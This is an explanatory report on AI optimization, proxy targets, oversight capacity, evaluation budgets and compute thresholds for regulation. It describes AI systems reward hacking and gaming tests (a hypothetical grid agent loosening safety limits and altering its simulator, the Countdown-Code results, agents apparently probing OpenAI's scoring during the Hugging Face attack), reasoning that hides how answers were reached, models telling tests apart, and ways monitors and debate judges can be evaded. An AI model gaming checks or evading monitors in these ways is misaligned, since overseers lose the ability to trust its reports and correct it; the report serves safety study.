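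Cannell's limits apply to hardware, and his 2022 article sets aside the efficiency of the brain's software. Those limits alone therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion on fixed chips. Even a perfectly efficient chip can run a wasteful program, and a software explosion would consist of replacing such programs with better ones.

Even if no software could be more efficient than the brain's, there might be room for large efficiency gains. Suppose human-level thought needs at least 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the first AI to reach that level uses 100 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Better software could then make the AI at most 400 times as efficient. At that limit, a cluster of 250,000 chips could run a million human-level AIs instead of 2,500. By Karnofsky's argument, that many AIs might matter a great deal even if none became cleverer than a person.

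Some researchers think software could far surpass the brain. One estimate discussed on Forethought's podcast extends the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind's 2022 finding about balancing model size against data, to brains. By this estimate, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this. The rule comes from language models predicting text, and extending it to a million years of experience goes far beyond the evidence.

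A limit on efficiency doesn't limit total capability. Human brains have to run on about 20 watts because people get their energy from food, but a data centre can draw far more. A site that draws 250 megawatts uses as much power as 12.5 million brains, so it could run about that many human-level minds if its hardware and software were as efficient as the brain.

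## Is a flawed target made worse by total optimization or by efficient optimization?

An AI system can do harm by doing extremely well at a target that isn't quite what people want, even if it doesn't seek control. Developers often can't measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of an AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the score as its proxy. The AI maximized its score by travelling in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

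The usual argument is that a flawed target causes worse failures the harder a system optimizes for it. A proxy tends to agree with the real goal on ordinary behaviour, because developers built and checked it on that behaviour. An output with an extreme score may be extremely good, or the proxy may have badly overrated it, and picking the highest of many scores selects for both. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. On this argument, the danger comes from the total optimization power applied to the proxy, whatever resources it took.

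*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its reward would rise along with the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

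### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

One simple way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer.

Researchers often measure how far this moves the outputs from the model's usual ones with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

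KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)), summed over every output x

Q(x) is the usual probability of output x, and P(x) is its probability after optimization. If optimization changes nothing, KL is zero. If the system now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 100, KL is the natural log of 100, or about 4.6 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

For best-of-n selection, the formula is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

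Selection makes the best answers n times as likely, which accounts for the log n. Lower-ranked answers gain less or become rarer, so averaging over all the answers that might be selected subtracts (n − 1)/n. With 10 samples, KL is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. With 1,000 samples, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Sampling a hundred times as much raises KL only about fourfold, much as blind search gains log₂ N bits from N tries.

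### The "gold" reward model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on the real goal changes as optimization against a proxy increases. Human judgements were expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

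The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. The researchers fitted one curve for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of KL, the curves are:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly that rate falls with further optimization. Both depend on the method and the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxy models. The table uses invented values for best-of-n, with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

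| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

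Some kinds of proxy error would never make the gold score fall. If the errors were bell-shaped noise, unrelated to an answer's quality, more optimization would always help, though by less than the rise in the proxy score. If that noise varied as much as quality does, half of each gain in the proxy score would be real. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better once they are far longer than anything in it.

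Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial model, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

The 2022 experiments covered only these two model sizes, though, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this kind of failure tends to appear only at the highest levels of optimization power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored their test, so the 2022 curves may not describe systems like them.

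### Equal KL does not mean equal damage

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n selection, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. At a given KL, one method could be past its peak while the other was still improving. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is not a suitable measure for comparing how much two different methods have optimized. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

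KL is also a poor guide to compute. In best-of-n selection it grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, but in reinforcement learning it grew with roughly the square of the number of training steps. If the fitted curves held far enough, this would make a great difference to how easily a developer could overshoot:

- With best-of-n, the gold score returns to zero at twice the d of its peak. In the table, that means going from 148 samples to 24 million, or about 160,000 times the compute.
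- With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the d of its peak. Since d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, that takes only about 2.7 times as many steps.

Brute-force sampling is therefore a slow way to ruin a result, and reinforcement learning leaves much less room for error.

### Reward hacking at inference

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high reward in a way its developers didn't want. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true score in best-of-n selection can change direction at most once as n increases. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that n but needs true scores for some of the answers, so a developer who can never measure the real goal wouldn't know when to stop increasing n.

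A separate safety check doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes systems that discard answers a safety model rejects and then choose the highest-scoring answer that is left. Unsafe answers that the safety model mistakenly accepts can still be chosen. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the check and has a higher reward than every safe answer, best-of-10 selects such an answer about 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. The safety model is equally accurate in both cases, but generating more answers makes it more likely that one of its mistakes is selected.

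A better proxy allows more optimization, but improving it takes a lot of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain in true reward:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K), roughly

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks doing harm. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 8,192 samples per prompt, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The √(log M) rule fitted the results well, although log M fitted almost equally well with the smallest proxy model. As in 2022, a reward model stood in for people, so the experiments can't show how well the rule describes human preferences.

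### Reward hacking during training

Best-of-n selection affects a model's answers only while it is being used, but training changes the model itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could earn reward by exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem. On a different programming benchmark, one model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards, and another's from 3% to 38%. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), cites evidence that such habits can develop into sabotage or pretending to share the developers' aims.

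Developers can limit how much training changes a model. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that confining the changes to fewer directions suppresses reward hacking more strongly, but may stop the model from learning what it should. Best-of-n selection has the same trade-off, because taking a single sample avoids over-optimization but gives up the improvement.

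### Does perfect optimization of a flawed target end in catastrophe?

Marklund and colleagues examine the extreme case, an agent that understands its environment and always chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, its results fall below a safety threshold unless the proxy contains enough information about what people want:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ a

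Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the highest of these chances. D is larger when optimizing an unrelated target would give results further below the threshold.

The paper suggests that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that an agent might need millions or billions of these descriptions in case the first outcomes prove unattainable. The theorem doesn't always require so much. If the threshold is an average reward of 0.5, an unrelated target would earn about 0.01 (with a margin for luck), and *a* is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare among those an optimizer might pick. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing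 about the others, or at most about a cluster of similar ones, whereas people and AI systems generalize more widely.

A second theorem in the paper, "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, there is a proxy for which some limited amount of optimization does better than none. Neither theorem includes the amount of compute the agent uses.

### Quantilizers

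If too much optimization is the problem, an agent could stop short of the best-scoring action. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1% for a 1% quantilizer, weighting each action by how likely a person would be to take it.

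Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its hidden harm, which is never negative.

1. Actions in the top fraction have a combined probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by q. All other actions get zero. (An action on the boundary may get less than its full share.)
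2. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before: Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
3. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline. If people's ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous or how the proxy is wrong. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely, so best-of-100 has the same ceiling on expected harm as a 1% quantilizer.

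The bound depends on q but not on compute. One program might draw a million human-like actions, rank them and pick one of the top 10,000. A better program might work out directly which actions belong in the top 1%, using a thousandth of the computation. Both would pick each action with essentially the same probability, so they would be equally safe. Limiting optimization needn't take very much computation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for a version that makes repeated decisions, and shows that computing this version is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

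### Objections to quantilizers

The guarantee is weakest for the tasks people would most like a superhuman AI to do. If only one human-like plan in a trillion would cure a disease, an agent would need a q of about 10⁻¹² to find one reliably, and the bound would allow a trillion times the baseline harm.

Repeated decisions cause a similar problem. A 10% quantilizer can make each action up to ten times as likely, so over six separate decisions it can make a particular sequence up to a million times as likely. A disaster that required six ordinary-looking steps could therefore become much more likely.

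Carey found that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance when an action can be much worse than the proxy suggests but not much better. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying people or maximizing the proxy. If neither is limited, only copying people has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might keep most of the hidden harms of human behaviour while losing the rare benefits that made up for them.

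In Carey's experiments with three simple games, quantilizers beat systems that maximized the proxy in every game. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, where a 1% quantilizer controlled a simulated hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These results modestly support quantilizing as a safer choice than maximizing, but they don't show that it is usually worth the extra risk over imitation.

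### Heavy-tailed errors

A limit on KL can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a system can then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL close to zero and no real improvement.

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a million points to a nonsense answer that a language model writes once in a million tries. A system that gives this answer once in 1,000 tries gains about 1,000 points on average, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 nats. Even picking the better of two answers from the original model produces a larger KL, about 0.19 nats. The nonsense answer has become 1,000 times as likely, but the KL stays small because it averages over all the answers and this one is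 still rare.

A 1% quantilizer would allow that answer at most once in 10,000 tries, because it limits each answer separately. Its bound on harm still holds when errors are heavy-tailed, provided the baseline harm is finite, but it may no longer be useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting only answers above some proxy score. If the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the true benefit approaches zero as the cutoff rises, because nearly all the highest scores are mistakes. A quantilizer with a very small q selects answers in much the same way.

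Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, where more optimization can raise the true value without limit. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched one of the models for strange text with unusually high scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13 nats. So heavy-tailed errors may not be a problem for reward models like these, and a proxy with a maximum score can't have unlimited errors of this kind. But a company's profit has no obvious maximum, and a few extreme results could dominate its average.

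### What a more efficient optimizer changes

If two systems choose each output with the same probabilities, they do the same damage per answer, regardless of how much compute each uses. The harm in these results depends on the total amount of optimization and on how the proxy is wrong. Efficiency matters because developers often limit their spending rather than optimization itself.

In the best-of-n table, the gold score peaks at 1.00 with 148 samples per answer. If a new method cuts the cost of each sample to a tenth and a developer at that peak keeps spending the same amount, n rises to 1,480 and the gold score falls to 0.93. With reinforcement learning, ten times as many steps could take the system far past the point where all the benefit is gone. A developer who kept KL at 4 nats with the same method could instead use the saving to answer ten times as many questions, without making the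 individual answers worse. The total harm from any remaining errors could still grow with the number of answers.

More efficient learning might also produce a better proxy from the same human judgements. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the ceiling on true reward holds no matter how well a system uses its M comparisons, so efficiency can't replace missing information about what people want. But the model assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to every other's. A system that generalized well from one judgement to many similar answers might do better, and could then safely optimize harder than one that learned less from the same data.

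## Which quantity matters for oversight?

Even when an AI system's target is flawed, developers can limit the damage if people, or tools they trust, check what the system does and correct it. This oversight gets harder as systems become more capable. Efficiency also makes it harder, because a system that reasons in fewer written steps leaves overseers too little to read, and one that uses few resources per task can produce far more output than they can check.

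### Can a weaker overseer catch up by spending more?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who already has the setting for the 80-switch lock needs one test to confirm it, while a blind search needs about 10²⁴ tests. An overseer can therefore be much less capable than the system it checks, at least when a quick check exists, which is rare for long programs and business plans.

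Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way around this in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If the claim is false, at least one of those totals must be false, so the opponent picks a false one and asks for the totals of its two halves. After ten rounds only one number is in dispute, and the judge checks it.

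In assisted critique, an AI points out possible flaws in a piece of work and a person decides whether they are real. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested an even simpler kind of help by having people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. These people did substantially better than either the model alone or people working without it. Debate has also done well in experiments. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

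These experiments don't show how large a difference in ability such help can cover. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

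The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when the gap is zero, 24% of the time when it is 200 points and 9% when it is 400.

The researchers rated each model's skill on each side of each game. For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to rise with general capability only within a certain range, since a weak enough model can't play at all and a strong enough one already plays perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple game where players take turns counting up to 21. They then tried four games that resemble oversight more closely.

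| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model has put into a program | opponent | 10.0% |
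| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much better than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, the more capable opponents won more often mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work, not because the faults were harder to spot.

All four percentages come from extending straight lines fitted to the results, and the one for Backdoor Code looks pessimistic. In the games the models actually played, even the strongest opponents barely did better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The models were also only role-playing, and in Wargames another model decided whether the escape had worked, which is very different from defending a real computer network.

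An overseer might do better by working up to the strongest system in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general capability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and the system it oversees.

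| Stages | Success if equally capable players are evenly matched | Success if the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Extra stages help only if the game already favours the overseer, and even then, adding too many makes oversight less effective. Developers would therefore gain more from finding kinds of oversight that favour the overseer than from adding stages to a kind that doesn't.

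Chatbot Arena's ratings reflect how good a model's answers are, regardless of the compute used to produce them, so these results concern the difference between two systems' raw capability. Engels and colleagues varied which models played but not how much compute an overseer could use. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) provides more direct evidence on the effect of compute. It reports that a weak monitor caught more of a strong agent's misbehaviour when the monitor used more compute, and that the extra compute helped more if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning.

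Some of this gain comes from repeated readings. If a monitor detects a planted fault on 10% of readings, and the readings are independent, 20 readings will catch it 88% of the time. But if each reading also raises a false alarm on 1% of honest programs, 20 readings will wrongly flag 18% of them. And a monitor that can't understand the fault will miss it on every reading.

Debate has a related weakness. A dishonest debater can build an argument of a thousand plausible steps with one flaw. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but need far more computation to find the flaw than the dishonest debater needed to hide it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Giving both debaters more compute may not help if refuting a lie takes much more compute than telling one.

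The best reply so far is mathematical. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites proofs by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues about "doubly-efficient" debate, in which an honest debater can win with modest computation against an opponent that uses vastly more. Later work by the same group sets out conditions under which debate works despite obfuscated arguments. The proofs concern idealized debaters and tasks that divide into steps a judge can check. They therefore show that the weakness isn't inevitable, but not that a real debate about a company's strategy would avoid it.

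Developers can also spend money on finding better methods of oversight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of this gap it closed:

share recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

If a weak supervisor scores 60% on its own, and a strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Brute force works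 well on problems with automatic scoring, and real oversight is difficult mostly because it has no automatic scoring.

A weaker overseer can partly close a capability gap by spending more, but the outcome still depends on what each side can achieve in total. The overseer's efficiency matters because it affects how much capability a given budget buys.

### Thinking on paper and thinking inside the model

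A language model's written reasoning gives overseers a readable record of how it reached its answer, which most software doesn't provide. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculation steps it can do in sequence before producing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and this creates the record.

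Two equally capable models can leave very different amounts of this writing, even if they use the same amount of compute. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token:

| | Parameters | Tokens of reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 100 billion | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Larger model | 10 trillion | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

If a larger and a smaller model reach the same answer with the same compute, they are equally capable of the task and equally efficient with compute. But if the larger model writes a hundredth as much text, it leaves overseers far less to read. The relevant quantity here is efficiency in visible steps, because comparing only the models' capabilities or compute use would miss this difference.

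In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tested how well models could solve fairly easy mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, without writing anything first. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, solved about half of the problems that would take a good student around three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at that rate had been doubling about every nine months, so it would reach nearly nine minutes by December 2026 if the trend continued. A model estimated the student times, and results for mathematics may not apply to other kinds of thinking, such as planning. But a few minutes is far less than the many hours of work the same models could do when free to write.

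Greenblatt also found that models could benefit from meaningless text. Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% when he added counting numbers after the problem or repeated the problem several times. The extra tokens gave the model more room to calculate without adding any information for an overseer, so a long record is not always useful.

The reasoning that models do write seems fairly readable so far. *Monitoring Monitorability* found most leading models fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In some cases a developer could replace a large model that thought briefly with a smaller one that thought for longer. The smaller model did equally well and was easier to monitor, but cost more to run. OpenAI's researchers call this extra cost a "monitorability tax".

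The tax is the extra cost of using a less efficient model for safety. Competition will push companies towards cheaper models, which may be harder to oversee, so companies might not pay the tax unless customers or governments ask them to.

Readability might also decline if models learn to control what they write. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which four models followed instructions about the form of their own reasoning only 2.9% of the time on average. This is reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning will struggle to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. But a small amount of extra training raised the figure to 8.8% on kinds of task that the training hadn't covered. Developers could cause a similar change by accident if they reward reasoning that looks harmless, since that reward is a proxy and a model can learn to satisfy it without behaving better.

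Sceptics object that a model's written reasoning may not be its real reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints about the answers to its test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that had little to do with how the model chose its answer.

The answer to this objection is that using a hint takes almost no thought, so the model doesn't need to write anything down. A model that has to work out a complicated plan does need to write, and some of the plan should show. METR's experiments, in which monitors detected a hidden second task more easily when that task was harder, support this. However, small models could learn to evade larger monitors. Overseers can therefore expect to see the reasoning behind an action only if that reasoning is too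 long for the model to do without writing. That limit rises as models get better at unwritten thinking, and a patient agent might stay under it by splitting a long plan into short pieces.

### More work than people can read

Cheap agents can defeat oversight without being cleverer than their overseers or hiding anything. They only have to produce more work than people have time to read:

share of work reviewed = reviewers × items each can review per day ÷ items produced per day

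Anthropic's own figures show how fast the denominator of this fraction can grow. Neely (2026) reports in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)* that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes per change, reading them all would have taken about 50 full-time reviewers in May and over 600 in September.

The rest of the company has the same problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their own agents wrote. Employees have responded by spending time on what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing.

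In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how well it oversees its AI agents. Park Jung-hwan (2026), in the Korean article *Anthropic releases three measures of its internal pace of AI development*, gives the August figures. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the company's most-used platform alone. An automated monitor checked every action the agents took and blocked 0.002% of them. People did about 50 reviews a week.

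If each of those 30,000 agents took 1,000 actions a week, which is only a guess, the weekly total would be 30 million actions, 600 blocks and 50 human reviews. People would review one case for every 600,000 actions, so almost all of the oversight would come from the monitor.

The figures don't show how well the monitor works. "100% coverage" means only that the monitor had a chance to block any misbehaviour, and a block rate of 0.002% could mean either that the agents almost never misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehaviour. As Park notes, outsiders would also need to know how often the monitor catches misbehaviour planted by testers, and would need independent experts to try to get past it.

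One could argue that volume is a problem only while people do the reviewing themselves. Efficiency gains that make agents cheaper also make AI reviewers cheaper, so a company whose agents do ten times as much work can run ten times as many reviewers. Anthropic already uses Claude to review proposed changes to its code. *When AI builds itself* reports that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website, in code written by some of the best engineers in the field. This is a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs.

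METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is a harder test of AI reviewers because there was so much to review. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigators used AI agents to help examine 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident. The investigators made some of their main findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Their experience suggests that AI can help search more records than people could read, but that people still have to check the conclusions.

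People can also check a random sample of the work. If one code change in 100 is harmful, a sample of 300 will contain at least one harmful change 95% of the time. But if an agent makes a single disastrous change among 30,000, a sample of the same size has only a 1% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to find frequent problems, but it will usually miss the rare events that many of the worst scenarios involve.

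People seem to keep supervising agents as they get used to them, but in a different way. A post in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* summarizes an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, though this helps only if the agent recognizes that it needs advice.

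Review capacity therefore depends on the efficiency of both agents and reviewers. Oversight keeps up if the cost of review falls as fast as the cost of the work, without review getting worse. Automated review might manage this, but human judgement can't because people read no faster than before. As agents get cheaper, people will see a smaller and smaller share of the work for themselves.

### What a test on a small budget can miss

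Before release, developers and outside testers try to find out whether a model can do dangerous things. They usually limit the compute it can use on each task, so they measure only what it can do within that limit. The danger depends on what it can do with the compute available to whoever misuses it.

When successes are rare, a tester and an attacker can get very different results from the same model. Suppose a model succeeds at a type of attack once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and might reasonably report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. At $10 per attempt, the tester has spent $1,000 and the attacker $30,000, which isn't much for a criminal group that expects to steal millions.

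A bigger budget can raise scores a great deal, as the results for repeated attempts, o3 and AISI's higher limits showed. It can even change whether AI agents outscore people. METR tested AI agents and human experts on AI research tasks in 2024. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. A company that had run only the two-hour test would have overestimated the agents' ability to do long projects. The agents of 2024 gained little from extra time, but later ones make much better use of it, so a short test today is more likely to underestimate their ability to do long projects.

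No tester can match every possible attacker's budget, and a sceptic might add that nearly any model would look dangerous in a test with unlimited spending. Testers can reasonably respond by testing at several budgets and publishing the whole curve. If a model solves 20% of tasks at $1 each, 30% at $10 and 40% at $100, extending that trend of 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget gives a forecast of 60% at $10,000. On 100 tasks, the three smaller tests cost about $11,000 in total, while testing at $10,000 per task would cost $1 million. The forecast will be too high if performance levels off, as it often does when a model can't check its own answers, and too low if a larger budget allows a strategy that the smaller ones didn't.

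Test scores can also overstate what a user would get. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. This should make companies cautious about replacing programmers. It is less reassuring about attacks, because a hacker's code needs to work only once and doesn't have to be tidy or easy to build on, which maintainers care about.

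More money won't solve every problem with testing. METR's *Notes* also describe evidence that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their alignment from tests of their capabilities, often because a test environment looks fake. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls for developers to compare models by a form of pretraining loss and to use it in shared safety standards. That measure doesn't depend on how much a tester lets a model spend on a task, but this also means it can't show what a large budget would add.

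A test result also goes out of date as prices fall, even if the model never changes. If the cost of an attempt drops tenfold in a year, the attack that cost $30,000 will cost $3,000, and many more people will be able to afford it. The tester could have foreseen this only by measuring what the model does on a budget that seemed extravagant at the time. If anyone can download the model's weights, the result has to hold for years, because nobody can withdraw the model once it becomes cheap to run.

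## Should rules limit compute, or capability?

Thorough tests are expensive and nobody can run them until a model exists, so governments want a cheaper way to decide which models need attention. The main laws so far use training compute. But compute measures what goes into training, so a rule based on it catches fewer dangerous models as methods become more efficient. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting a measured result of training instead.

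### Why laws count training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must test it for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times as high. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release such a model. The most demanding duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

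In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute makes a good first filter. More compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. A developer can estimate training compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned training time. An inspector can check the estimate without judging how good the model is. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a compute threshold doesn't affect most small developers. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute to pick out models for direct examination, not to determine which safety measures a model needs.

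California's criteria for revising its definitions favour the same qualities. According to the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*, the definitions should be simple, outsiders should be able to verify who meets them, and developers should, if possible, know before training whether the law covers them.

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models had begun to beat much larger ones, and developers could improve a trained model by letting it use more compute at inference. If governments did use compute thresholds, she wanted them adjusted as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk.

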